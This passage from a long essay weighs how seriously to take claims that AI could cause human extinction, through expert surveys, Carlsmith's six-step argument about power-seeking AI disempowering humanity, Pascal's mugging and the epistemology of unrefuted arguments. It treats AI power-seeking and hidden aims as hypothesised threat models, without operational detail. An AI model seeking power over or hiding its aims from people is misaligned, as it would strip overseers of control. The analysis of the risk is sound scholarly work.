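AI Impacts thinks the sample also probably underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less. People from those companies who speak in public are not a random selection either. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes interviews that the non-profit Palisade Research conducted with current and former staff. One of them, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at no less than 10% and called this absurdly high. Palisade says that it found its interviewees through its own contacts and that members of safety teams are overrepresented.

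Individual estimates are also hard to compare. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports Hubinger's figure alongside two others. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50% without giving a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Williams could agree with Hubinger's number for the next decade if he thought a slowdown very likely.

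Other polls measure expectations of catastrophe, which can be much milder than extinction. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged 18 of 24 AI risks more than 10% likely to have catastrophic outcomes by 2030 if nothing changed. Losses of more than $100 billion, on the scale of Hurricane Katrina's in 2005, were enough to count as catastrophic. According to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*, more than four in ten of the 103 AI researchers Cybernews polled in October 2026 put the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at 10% or higher.

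It is not clear whose opinion should count. An AI researcher may know a lot about how training works, which bears on whether AI systems will have dangerous goals, but little about pandemics, military command or how governments behave in a crisis. Superforecasters have good records on questions that are settled within a few years, but nobody has a record on human extinction. Some critics, such as the philosopher Carissa Véliz, distrust predictions about AI's future more generally.

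The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* makes it harder to argue that superforecasters are calm about extinction risk only because they underestimate AI. In spring 2026 the institute asked when an AI model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median superforecaster expected this by 2028, two years earlier than the median expert.

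Agreement among experts is also weaker evidence when their judgments are not independent. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, put the AI Impacts question to 241 language models from 33 developers. Their median answer was 10%, the same as the researchers' median in the newest survey. Kauk points out that the models' answers are not independent judgments and probably reflect their training data, which includes earlier polls of experts. The 241 answers therefore add almost nothing to what the polls had shown. Human researchers read the same essays and talk to the same colleagues, so the answers of 1,580 researchers are surely more than a single piece of evidence but fewer than 1,580 independent ones.

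### What persistent disagreement supports

Hanania reports in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter of respondents to the newest AI Impacts survey put the chance of extinction or extreme disempowerment at 1% or less, half at 10% or less, and a quarter at 25% or more. He writes that outsiders can usually trust an expert consensus, but that here "the field can't agree on anything".

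About three quarters of respondents to the AI Impacts survey put the chance at 1% or more, so most agreed that it is not tiny. The survey is good evidence against the claim that only a few eccentrics worry about AI. It is much weaker evidence for any particular number, because the answers changed with the wording of the question and most respondents have no special knowledge of half the argument. It can't support a probability for extinction specifically, because respondents weren't asked about extinction separately.

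Persistent disagreement about whether AI will kill everyone counts against being nearly certain either way, but it doesn't favor either answer. If either side had a short, decisive argument, 22 able people who had studied one another's reasons for weeks would probably have noticed it. This is a problem for Yudkowsky and Soares, who are nearly certain, and for people who call the risk made up. Either party could still be right. Kelly would tell them to look at the argument itself, and if it is decisive, other people's failure to see this doesn't weaken it.

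Uncertainty about whom to trust has an awkward consequence for sceptics. Take the final medians from the institute's 2023 project, and suppose that someone thinks there is a nine-in-ten chance that the sceptics' 0.12% is the right figure and a one-in-ten chance that the concerned group's 20% is:

0.9 × 0.0012 + 0.1 × 0.20 ≈ 0.021, or about 2%

Although she agrees with the sceptics almost entirely, her credence is more than seventeen times theirs. It would be below 1% only if she gave the concerned group less than a one-in-twenty chance of being right. Whether a government should act on a figure like 2% also depends on the costs and stakes.

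A sceptic can object that this arithmetic would let any group of alarmists raise everyone's credence just by naming a large number. If a sect is certain that the world will end next year, giving it a one-in-ten chance of being right would mean a 10% chance of doomsday. The objection is correct, so a group's opinion deserves weight only if there is some reason to think the group is a good judge of the question. The sect has given no such reason. The case for listening to the concerned group rests on its knowledge of AI and on arguments that others can inspect, but its opinion should be discounted for the likelihood that many people took up the subject because they were already worried. A sceptic who has examined those arguments and found them poor can stay at 0.12%, but she has no good reason to be that sure if all she knows is that the experts disagree.

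## How probability and stakes decide whether a disputed argument deserves attention

A conclusion that depends on many doubtful premises seems bound to have a tiny probability. Steven Pinker made this complaint in a 2023 exchange with Richard Hanania, excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk*. He wrote that people who fear AI add one dubious assumption to another until the deduction "exponentiates our ignorance with each link in the chain of hypotheticals". If he is right, a busy person could skip the argument without working out which premise is false, because multiplying the premises' probabilities would give a result too small to worry about.

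Whether that happens depends on how many links there are and how weak each one is.

### Carlsmith's six steps

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joseph Carlsmith, then working at Open Philanthropy, estimated how likely it is that by 2070 humanity will permanently lose power to AI systems it can't control, an outcome broader than extinction. He considered systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as research or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and they understand what they would gain from having power over people. Carlsmith divided his version of the argument into steps and gave each one a probability, assuming all the earlier steps are true.

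| Step | Carlsmith's probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that wouldn't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some systems in use do seek power in this way, and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
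| 5. They go on to disempower nearly all of humanity for good | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. This is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it drastically reduces the value of humanity's future | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith thought two of the six steps more likely false than true, and he still arrived at about 5%. Pinker's complaint would be fair against a much longer chain, since thirty steps at 65% each would give about two in a million. But six steps don't reduce a probability to almost nothing unless at least one is very improbable, and it is reasonable to ask a sceptic who thinks one is to say which.

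Carlsmith cautioned readers not to put much weight on his numbers. He got about 1% when he used low figures throughout and about 40% when he used high ones. His central estimate varied between 1% and 10%, depending partly on his mood. In May 2022 he raised it to more than 10%. In November 2025, in a post about leaving Open Philanthropy for Anthropic, he wrote that the technology had a "double-digit" probability of destroying humanity's entire future.

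In 2023 a group of superforecasters reviewed the report and went through the same six steps. Their overall estimate was 1%, compared with Carlsmith's 5%, but these totals don't show where they disagreed. The superforecasters gave higher figures than he did for the first three steps and much lower ones for the rest. They differed most on the fifth step, which they put at 5% and he put at 40%. So they thought it more likely than he did that people would build dangerous systems, but were far more confident that people would contain the damage.

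### Two ways to get the multiplication wrong

Multiplying conditional probabilities is always legitimate. People go wrong when they choose the numbers.

One mistake is to treat steps that depend on each other as though they were independent. Suppose a student has to pass three exams, and her tutor gives her an even chance in each. If the results were independent, her chance of passing all three would be 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%. But passing the first exam would suggest that she has been studying, so the tutor might then give her an 80% chance in the second and, after another pass, 90% in the third. Her chance of passing all three would then be 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9, or 36%, nearly three times as high.

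Carlsmith himself warns that someone estimating the fifth step has to imagine a world in which AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage, and can easily keep thinking about today's world instead. It is less clear whether correcting this mistake should raise or lower the estimate. Damage on that scale would be evidence that companies and governments are careless, which makes worse trouble more likely, but it would also frighten governments, which sometimes leads them to act.

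It is also a mistake to forget that the conclusion can be true when a premise is false. Carlsmith's 5% estimate is the product of six probabilities, so it covers only futures in which all six steps happen. It excludes cases in which someone builds a power-seeking system out of curiosity, without a strong incentive, or a less sophisticated system seizes power. He thought such cases might add a percentage point or two. The estimate also excludes catastrophes in which people misuse AI, so it doesn't measure the total danger from AI.

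Some critics think the way the argument is divided into steps pushes the risk estimate down. *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* criticizes Carlsmith for asking what has to go wrong for a catastrophe to happen, when he could have asked what has to go right for humanity to reach safety. This choice can change the estimate a lot. Suppose safety requires four things, and someone gives each an 80% chance if the earlier ones have gone well. The chance that all four go well is 0.8⁴, or about 41%, so the chance that something goes wrong is about 59%. People dislike giving extreme probabilities to individual steps, so whoever chooses the steps has some control over the final estimate.

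People who believe in the risk can misuse this kind of reasoning too. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* describes how someone can list many routes to an outcome and slightly overestimate the probability of each. Ten independent routes at 5% each give a 40% chance that at least one occurs, even if nobody had a good reason for choosing 5% over 0.5%. At 0.5% each, the total would be about 5%.

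Carlsmith tried to check for the first of these distortions by compressing his argument into three steps, to which he assigned probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%. He got about 5% again. This is mildly reassuring, though he already knew his first answer, which may have influenced the new estimates.

### When the argument itself may be wrong

Suppose a report concludes that the probability of some catastrophe is one in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a reader who adopts that number is assuming that the report contains no serious mistake. Writing *X* for the catastrophe and *A* for "the argument is sound", they use the general form of the rule from the bakery example:

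P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

The report gives only P(X | A), the probability of catastrophe if its argument is sound. If a reader thinks there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the argument is flawed and, in that case, a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe, the second half of the formula is one in a million. That is a thousand times the report's figure, so almost all the risk comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

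Even careful people make such mistakes when a lot is at stake. In 1946, physicists at Los Alamos wrote up their proof that a bomb would not ignite the air. Eight years later, the same laboratory's Castle Bravo bomb exploded with a force of 15 megatons, though its designers had predicted between 4 and 8. They had overlooked the contribution of one form of lithium. The fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

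The formula can be applied to both sides of the AI dispute, here with invented numbers. Say that a sceptic has an argument that puts the chance of extinction by AI at one in a million. She is 95% sure that the argument is sound, and if it isn't, she would put the chance at 2%:

0.000001 × 0.95 + 0.02 × 0.05 ≈ 0.001, or 0.1%

Her argument is a good one by her own lights, and her credence should still be a thousand times higher than its conclusion. Now take someone who has read an argument that puts the chance at 99%. He thinks it has a 20% chance of being sound and would otherwise say 2%:

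0.99 × 0.20 + 0.02 × 0.80 ≈ 0.21, or 21%

Doubt about the argument has lowered this figure from 99% to 21%. Ord and colleagues note that uncertainty about an argument raises a very low estimate and lowers a very high one. The reader has to study an alarming argument because the final estimate depends almost entirely on how plausible it is. If the argument is reassuring, she also has to ask how high she would put the risk if it failed.

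#### The collider

Ord and colleagues tested their formula on a dispute about the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva. Before it started up in 2008, critics feared that its collisions might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. An earlier collider at Brookhaven in the United States had raised similar fears, mainly about "strange matter", a hypothetical substance that might convert everything it touched into more of itself.

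Physicists replied that cosmic rays constantly strike the Moon and the stars with greater energy than any human machine can produce, without destroying them. One analysis based on this fact put the chance of a strange-matter disaster at Brookhaven below two in a billion per year. Ord and colleagues counted about thirty steps in that analysis. If each step had only a one-in-10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the estimated chance of disaster.

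After the Brookhaven machine had run for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed a flaw in the safety argument. The Earth's survival is poor evidence that such disasters are rare, because if one had destroyed the Earth, nobody would be here to observe it. They corrected for this and calculated a risk below one in a trillion per year.

Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano offered three arguments that the Geneva collider was safe, each meant to hold if the previous one failed. Any black holes it made should evaporate at once. If they didn't, they should keep their electric charge, and then any danger would already have been evident from the black holes that cosmic rays make. If they were both stable and neutral, either they would absorb the Earth too slowly to matter, or similar black holes made by cosmic rays would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still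 see.

Ord and colleagues admired this layered approach but didn't think it was enough. If society would tolerate an experiment with an expected toll of 1,000 deaths, the probability of a disaster that killed all 6.5 billion people then alive had to be below about 1.5 in ten million. If the safety case had a one-in-10,000 chance of containing a serious error, the chance of disaster given an error had to be below 0.15%. They saw no argument for being that confident, and they wanted people from other disciplines to investigate further.

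*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ at an Oxford conference. No one is that reliable at physics, so the figure can only be a probability that assumes the theory is right. Ord and colleagues have the stronger argument on that point, but they are less convincing about the 0.15%. The Brookhaven analysis was flawed, yet when Tegmark and Bostrom corrected it, they still concluded that the machine was safe. Most flawed arguments for safety probably have true conclusions, since most things people do don't destroy the planet, and it can be right to do something, such as dropping a pencil, without being able to prove it safe.

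Ord and colleagues discuss the pencil example. Nobody has described any way in which dropping the pencil would end the world, so *not* dropping it seems just as likely to end it, and the two possibilities cancel out. People have described a way AI could end the world, and that account has survived some scrutiny. This is a reason to assign a higher P(X | not A) when A is a reassuring argument about AI than when A is one about pencils, but it doesn't determine the value.

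### Finding out is cheaper than acting

How likely must a danger be before it deserves attention? The answer depends on what attention costs and what people could do with the result. An inquiry is worth making when

(chance that it changes a decision × gain from the better decision) > cost of the inquiry

This is the earlier formula for a theory worth pursuing, with "learning something" narrowed to learning something that alters what one does.

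Suppose an engineer tells a town council that the dam above the town may have a hidden crack. The councillors think there is a 3% chance that the crack exists. A cracked dam would have a 50% chance of failing, and a failure would do £100 million of damage, so a crack would mean an expected loss of £50 million. Reinforcing the dam would remove the danger and cost £6 million. A £100,000 survey would show for certain whether there is a crack.

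Without a survey, the expected loss is 3% of £50 million, or £1.5 million. Reinforcing the dam would cost £6 million, so on present evidence the council should not do it. But if a survey finds a crack, reinforcing the dam would avoid a £50 million loss, for a net gain of £44 million. There is a 3% chance of this, so the survey is worth £1.32 million on average, more than thirteen times its cost.

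With these figures, reinforcing the dam without a survey makes sense only if the chance of a crack is above 12%, but commissioning the survey makes sense if it is above about 0.23%. Between those figures, the council should take the engineer seriously enough to commission the survey, but not reinforce the dam yet. A councillor who says "I don't believe there's a crack, so why pay for a survey?" has confused the two thresholds, and so has an engineer who thinks that a vote for the survey commits the council to the building work.

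The philosopher Huw Price thinks public debate about AI often goes wrong in the first of these ways. The title of Price (2023), *Big Bang, Low Bar*, is his slogan for the principle that the worse a possible disaster is, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. He mainly criticizes a *Nature* editorial that told people to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. Price says he isn't taking a side on the size of the risk. He thinks *Nature* would have needed extraordinary certainty to dismiss it, and had not assembled the expertise to claim that certainty.

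He compares the case with the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. Engineers had warned that cold weather could make the seals in the booster rockets fail, but managers overruled them. NASA's management had aimed for one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, while its engineers told the physicist Richard Feynman that the risk was about one in 100. A needless delay would have cost money, but the wrongly approved launch killed seven people. Hospitals likewise accept many false alarms about heart attacks because missing a real one is much worse.

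*Nature*'s editors could reply that officials who spend a month on superintelligence can't spend that month on biased hiring software. This is true, and the formula should count the lost work. But it supports giving the remote danger less attention. Giving it none would be justified only if the lost work were very valuable or the danger very improbable.

The dam is simpler than AI in that the survey settles the question, while no available study would settle what a superintelligence would do. By this formula, an inquiry that could not change anyone's decision has no value, whatever the stakes. Research that informs a specific decision, such as testing a particular model before release to see whether it hides its aims, therefore has more value than another essay on whether extinction is 5% or 15% likely, which has little.

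### Pascal's mugging

If enormous stakes can make up for low probabilities, someone can exploit this by inventing enormous stakes. Eliezer Yudkowsky named this problem *Pascal's mugging* in 2007, after the mathematician Blaise Pascal, who had argued that people should believe in God because an infinite reward outweighs any finite cost. In the best-known version, published by Nick Bostrom in 2009, a mugger who has forgotten to bring a weapon asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring back far more tomorrow. When Pascal refuses, the mugger claims to have magical powers and offers him an immense number of extra days of happy life.

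Suppose Pascal values his wallet at ten happy days and thinks there is a one-in-a-quadrillion chance (10⁻¹⁵) that the mugger is telling the truth. If the mugger promises him 10¹⁸ happy days for the wallet, the expected reward is 1,000 days, so Pascal hands it over if he goes by expected value. If he lowers his probability, the mugger can raise the offer.

Almost everyone thinks that Pascal should keep his wallet, but it is hard to say why. The obvious proposal is to ignore probabilities below some threshold. In the eighteenth century the naturalist Buffon suggested one in 10,000. He took this to be the chance that a healthy 56-year-old man would die within the next day, which such a man doesn't worry about. The philosopher Bradley Monton has suggested roughly one in two quadrillion. These thresholds differ by a factor of 200 billion, and neither man can point to an important difference between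 chances just above his threshold and chances just below it.

Whether a risk falls below a threshold also depends on how one divides it up. The chance of dying on any one car journey is far below one in 10,000, so someone who applied Buffon's threshold to each journey separately would never wear a seat belt, even though an American's lifetime chance of dying in a crash is about one in a hundred. Similarly, a 0.2% chance of extinction over the coming century is well above Buffon's threshold, but the equivalent annual chance, about one in 50,000, is below it.

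Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas found a deeper difficulty. In their example, a dying woman holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a 0.999 chance of ten years, then to swap that for a hundred years at 0.999 times that probability, and so on. Each trade looks excellent because it multiplies the prize by ten for a tiny extra risk, but after 50,000 of them her chance of getting anything is about two in 10²². To avoid this, she has to refuse some trade that looks as good as the first, or prefer each ticket to the one before and still not prefer the last to the first. Both options are hard to accept, and philosophers have not agreed on a solution.

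#### Is 10% a Pascalian probability?

One doesn't need to solve Pascal's mugging to decide whether the AI case is an example of it. A 1% chance of death is enough to make people cancel a holiday or change a medicine, and Hubinger's estimate of AI extinction risk is more than ten times that. Even the 0.12% that the sceptical forecasters ended up with in 2023 is twelve times Buffon's threshold. Price dismisses the objection because the probabilities that worried experts claim are very far from tiny.

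Price's answer is a little too quick, because anyone can claim a large probability. A mugger could say that there is a 10% chance he has magical powers. The relevant probability is the listener's own credence after she has considered who is speaking and why, and Price does say that any practical response has to rely on the expertise of the people raising the alarm. A listener who had examined the argument and put the chance at one in a trillion would be in Pascal's position and could dismiss it. But Ord and colleagues' formula makes such a low credence hard to reach. If she gave herself even a one-in-a-thousand chance of having misjudged the matter, and a 1% chance of extinction in that case, her credence would be at least one in 100,000.

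The size of a risk is also different from how much one person can change it. Suppose a thousand researchers could together lower the chance of extinction by one percentage point. Each one's share would be about one in 100,000, which Buffon would ignore. The share of someone who gives fifty dollars to support them would be much smaller still. At this level the comparison with Pascal becomes somewhat persuasive. But a single vote in a national election also has a tiny chance of changing the result, and most people don't regard the appeal to vote as a confidence trick. Unlike handing a wallet to the mugger, these contributions are part of a joint effort that has a fair chance of mattering.

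### Chappell and Bengio

The philosopher Richard Chappell has tried to find the weakest premises that would still justify concern. His minimal argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Nothing in principle prevents people from building superintelligence, and nobody can be confident that it is more than ten years away. There is at least a 1% chance that it will arrive within the decade.
2. Nobody can be confident that humanity would survive it.
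3. A credible risk, in the near term, that humanity will lose power or die out calls for urgent investigation and for investment in precautions.

So AI calls for both. Someone can accept this and still think that superintelligence will almost certainly not arrive soon and that humans would probably survive it. If superintelligence has a 1% chance of arriving within the decade and a 10% chance of causing disaster if it arrives, the risk over the decade is 0.1%. Chappell stresses that this is very different from predicting that anything will happen.

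A critic of the first premise can argue that superintelligence might arrive in any of many decades, so any particular one should get a probability well under 1%, and that present language models lack abilities it would need. Chappell replies that decades aren't all alike. He suggests imagining a list, drawn up at the end of history, of the fifty or hundred greatest periods of breakthrough in computing before superintelligence. The present period would surely be on it. It doesn't follow that the last breakthrough is close, since Charles Babbage's designs of the 1830s would also be on the list, and a working general-purpose computer took another century. But the critic needs to be 99% sure that this decade is like Babbage's, which is difficult when so many past predictions about what AI could not do have failed.

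The third premise is easier to challenge because it covers both investigation and investment in precautions, and the dam example shows that one can be justified without the other. One can also object that a 1% risk justifies *more* work only if the existing work is insufficient and further work would help. AI companies, universities and governments already spend money on AI safety, and a sceptic may doubt that anyone can usefully study a machine that doesn't exist. If the sceptic is right, additional spending could be wasted even if the risk is real. Chappell's argument therefore needs some evidence that safety research is effective, and he admits he doesn't know much about that research.

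Yoshua Bengio, who is among the most cited computer scientists and chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, asks for more than Chappell does. His *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* responds to people who have told him not to worry because human-level AI is far away, because it will be kind, or because companies will have no motive to build anything dangerous. He gives each of them much the same answer, which is that there is a plausible account of how the race to build such systems could end badly, nobody knows how to guarantee that it won't, and the stakes are as high as they could be. He argues that anyone who concludes there is nothing to worry about needs very strong evidence, and he thinks his opponents mostly offer intuitions.

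He bases this on the *precautionary principle*, which usually recommends acting against a serious or irreversible harm before anyone has proved that it will happen. It succeeds as an argument for attention, for the reasons Price gives. High stakes lower how probable a danger must be to deserve examination, but they aren't evidence that it will happen. A sceptic who finds the extinction claim improbable can therefore agree with Bengio that it deserves study without changing her estimate.

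As an argument for slowing AI down, the principle needs help, because delay can also do serious and irreversible harm. If AI would have cured a disease in 2035 and regulators put this off until 2036, the people who die in between are dead for good. Bengio accepts that one has to weigh both sides, and says it may be worth finding the cure for cancer a bit later in order to invest in controlling the risks. A rough calculation shows what this depends on. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a year's delay would cost five million lives in lost medical progress. There are about eight billion people alive, and

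5,000,000 / 8,000,000,000 ≈ 0.0006

so the delay saves more lives than it costs if it lowers the probability of extinction by more than about 0.06 percentage points. For someone who puts the total risk at 10%, that is a very modest demand. For someone who puts it at 0.05%, no delay could possibly meet it. Their dispute about policy therefore turns on their numbers, although both can agree that the subject is worth studying.

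### Are the numbers good enough to govern by?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think that nobody has numbers good enough for that purpose. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they consider three ways to estimate a probability. The first is to count past cases, as a car insurer does, but no machine has ever caused human extinction, and it is unclear which past events are similar enough to count. The second is to calculate from a well-tested theory, as an astronomer does with an asteroid's orbit, but no well-tested theory describes how superintelligence would behave. The third is personal judgement, and they regard the resulting estimates as feelings expressed as numbers.

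They also doubt that a good forecasting record on other questions helps, because the usual scoring methods barely penalise forecasters for exaggerating small risks. The *Brier score*, a common measure, penalises a forecaster by the square of the error. Saying 60% for events that happen half the time adds an average penalty of 0.1², or 0.01. Saying 1% for events that happen once in 10,000 times exaggerates the risk a hundredfold but adds an average of only about 0.0001, so someone could do this for years and still look like an excellent forecaster.

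There is plenty of evidence that the risk is hard to estimate. Carlsmith's reviewers all used his six steps, yet *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too* reports that their highest and lowest answers differed by a factor of about a million. In September 2026, Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* stated that there is no scientific way to determine the odds. The result also depends on how estimates are combined. In *Dissolving AI Risk*, Bates modelled the uncertainty about each step of such an argument and arrived at a best estimate of 1.6%, with the true risk more likely than not to be below 3%. He warns that averages mislead when estimates are spread over several orders of magnitude. But the few high values that pull up an average are also the ones that worry a cautious person, so it isn't clear that a decision-maker should give them less weight.

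Narayanan and Kapoor favour policies that make sense across a wide range of risk estimates, such as those that make society better able to withstand attacks of any kind. They object to expensive restrictions justified only by a disputed probability of extinction. They also argue, much as Rawls did, that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable citizens reject.

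Defenders of probability estimates can reply that a government can't avoid betting. If it permits the training of a very powerful model, it is acting as though the risk were acceptable, even if nobody has estimated it. Carlsmith similarly says that people's actions often express bets about the future even when they make no forecast. Price adds that the probabilities in risk management are usually rough and contested, and that *Challenger*'s engineers had no large statistical trials to draw on either.

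As this reply points out, refusing to estimate a risk doesn't remove the need to decide. But *Challenger*'s engineers had designed the rockets whose failure they predicted, and they had data on how the seals behaved in the cold. Their prediction was very different from a guess about superintelligence, even if Price is correct that the difference is one of degree. It seems reasonable to use a number like Carlsmith's to see where people disagree and which step most needs study, but unreasonable to base a tax or a prison sentence on it. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is about policy, so it doesn't undermine the case for inquiry. When nobody knows whether a risk is 0.01% or 10%, finding out would be valuable, provided that somebody has an idea how.

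### Thorstad on what is at stake

The calculation also depends on the size of the loss. Many people who worry about extinction count everyone who might live in the future as well as those alive now, which makes even a slight reduction in the risk look overwhelmingly valuable. The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023) that people who think extinction is likely will struggle to justify that conclusion.

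In his simplest model, each century in which humanity survives has the same value, *v*, and each carries the same risk of extinction, *r*. The expected value of the future, this century included, is then

v × (1 − r) / r

If the risk is 20% per century, this comes to 4*v*. Humanity can expect only about four more centuries' worth of value, because something will probably kill it before long. Suppose people lower this century's risk by a fraction *f* of its current level and leave later centuries as they were. The gain is *f* × *v*, which doesn't depend on *r*, so being more pessimistic about the risk doesn't make the gain any larger. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth a tenth of a century's value, and eliminating it is worth one century's value, which is a great deal but not astronomical.

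The usual reply is that the present is unusually dangerous and later centuries will be much safer. Some people expect a well-behaved superintelligence to keep the risk low from then on. If they are right, surviving this century would open up a very long future, and reducing the risk now would again be enormously valuable. Thorstad answers that the risk would have to fall very far and stay low for a very long time, and he thinks the arguments that it will are weak.

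He also thinks that writers on existential risk tend to overestimate it. In his essay series *Exaggerating the Risks*, he examines claims about climate change, engineered disease and AI. He objects that Carlsmith needs far more support to move from the claim that power would help a system achieve almost any goal to the claim that real systems are likely to seek enough power to disempower humanity.

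If Thorstad is right about that, Carlsmith's third step may be much too high. Dividing it by ten, from 40% to 4%, lowers the total from 5% to 0.5%. That would remove most of the case for drastic action but still leave a risk several times higher than the sceptical forecasters' 0.12%.

Thorstad's point about the future doesn't remove the eight billion people alive today from the calculation, and Gowers counted only them when he arrived at eight million lives saved. When only living people count, a greater risk does make prevention more valuable, because more of them are in danger. Their lives are enough to support the argument for attention. Anyone who argues for spending almost everything on preventing extinction must also count future lives, and so must answer Thorstad by explaining why the centuries after this one will be safe.

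## Rejecting an argument without finding its flaw

Here is a proof that 2 + 2 = 5:

1. Both 16 − 36 and 25 − 45 equal −20, so 16 − 36 = 25 − 45.
2. Adding 81/4 to each side gives 16 − 36 + 81/4 = 25 − 45 + 81/4.
3. Each side is now a perfect square: (4 − 9/2)² = (5 − 9/2)².
4. Taking the square root of each side gives 4 − 9/2 = 5 − 9/2.
5. Adding 9/2 to each side gives 4 = 5. Since 2 + 2 = 4, it follows that 2 + 2 = 5.

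Plenty of people can follow every line and still fail to spot the mistake. They shouldn't become any less confident that 2 + 2 = 4. (The mistake is in the fourth line. The brackets work out at −1/2 and 1/2, which have the same square but are different numbers.)

So it can be right to reject an argument you can't refute. Someone who has never studied AI and has no answer to Yudkowsky and Soares may want to reject their book's argument in the same way. Whether she is entitled to do so depends on what entitles people to reject the proof.

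### Fantl's case for a closed mind

Jeremy Fantl, in *The Limitations of the Open Mind* (2018), extends this treatment of trick proofs to controversial questions in politics, religion and science. He calls an argument misleading when it supports a false conclusion. His reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. A person can know that a conclusion is false, and go on knowing it after meeting an argument for it in which she can find no flaw.
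2. If she knows that the conclusion is false, she knows that the argument for it is misleading.
3. If she knows that an argument is misleading, she should disregard it.

Therefore she should sometimes disregard an argument even though she can't say what is wrong with it.

To support the claim about knowledge, Fantl describes a murderer who learns that somebody else's fingerprints are on the weapon. He has no idea how they got there, and the evidence would convince many people that he is innocent. But he remembers committing the murder, so he still knows that he did it.

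Few people arguing about politics or history have anything as good as the murderer's memory to rely on. Fantl thinks they can still know controversial things, such as that Lee Harvey Oswald acted alone in killing President Kennedy. He draws on Thomas Kelly, who says that someone who can't find the flaw in an argument should ask what best explains her failure. Her belief may be wrong, or a clever person may have built a bad argument whose flaw she can't spot, which happens often. Kelly thinks that keeping her belief can be a modest response, because it may come from a low opinion of her own ability to spot mistakes.

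Fantl thinks people should act on what they know about arguments, just as someone who knows that a glass contains petrol shouldn't drink from it. It therefore seems harmless to disregard an argument one knows is misleading. But this principle also seems to allow anyone who knows something to ignore all later evidence against it. Fantl answers that new evidence can destroy knowledge. If many historians said on television that George Washington was not the first American president, a viewer would no longer know that he was, so she couldn't ignore them.

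A reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that, on Fantl's principle, the viewer should have changed the channel before the historians began, while she still had her knowledge, and calls this "ostrich epistemology". The objection is good, although learning that many historians are about to deny a claim is already a reason to doubt that claim. Similarly, someone who hears that hundreds of AI researchers and executives have signed a warning about extinction has learned something relevant before reading any of their arguments.

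Fantl also distinguishes two ways of engaging with an argument. To engage *open-mindedly*, a person must be willing to become less confident in her view if she spends time on the argument, finds every step compelling and can't find a flaw. She engages *closed-mindedly* if she studies the argument carefully but won't become less confident, whatever she finds. Fantl thinks a person normally shouldn't engage open-mindedly with an argument she knows is misleading. He thinks she often shouldn't engage closed-mindedly either, so sometimes she shouldn't engage at all.

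In *Let Me Think About It More*, Nathan Ballantyne (2024) suggests that open-mindedness might be only a commitment to keep thinking, with no promise about whether one will change one's mind. Fantl replies that a scholar could spend his life on Zeno's arguments that nothing moves without once worrying that they might be right. It would be odd to call him open-minded about them. A sceptic who reads every new paper on AI risk might be in the same position.

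### Does it help to be an amateur?

Fantl argues that a lack of expertise can make it easier to keep knowledge when faced with a misleading argument. An expert who can't find a flaw in the argument should be surprised, because she is good at finding flaws. An amateur shouldn't be surprised, so his failure to find a flaw is only weak evidence that the argument is sound.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an expert and an amateur each give some claim a 1% chance of being true. Each reads an argument for it and finds no flaw. If the claim is true, each had a 90% chance of finding none. If it is false, the expert had only a 5% chance of finding none, and the amateur had an 80% chance. Each should multiply her starting odds, 1/99, by the ratio of the two chances:

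Expert: 1/99 × 0.90/0.05 ≈ 0.18, which is a probability of about 15%

Amateur: 1/99 × 0.90/0.80 ≈ 0.011, which is a probability of about 1.1%

The expert has some rethinking to do, while the amateur can carry on almost as before.

Ballantyne agrees that people can sometimes dismiss arguments they can't fault. His example is an article in which industry-funded scientists deny that anyone has shown that smoking causes cancer. But he thinks a reader is entitled to dismiss it because she knows that experts agree about smoking and can see why these scientists might be biased, not because she is weak in statistics.

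Fantl thinks the *felt obviousness* of a claim can sometimes give an amateur knowledge, even if she doesn't know what experts believe. For example, she may know that nobody has psychic powers even if she can't fault the statistics in studies presented as evidence of them. Ballantyne answers that a person's sense of what is obvious is reliable only if it has been trained on enough of the relevant evidence, and an amateur's usually hasn't. He also imagines the amateur recognizing that an expert who found no flaw would have to change her mind at least a little, and asking why she herself should stay confident merely because she never did the work.

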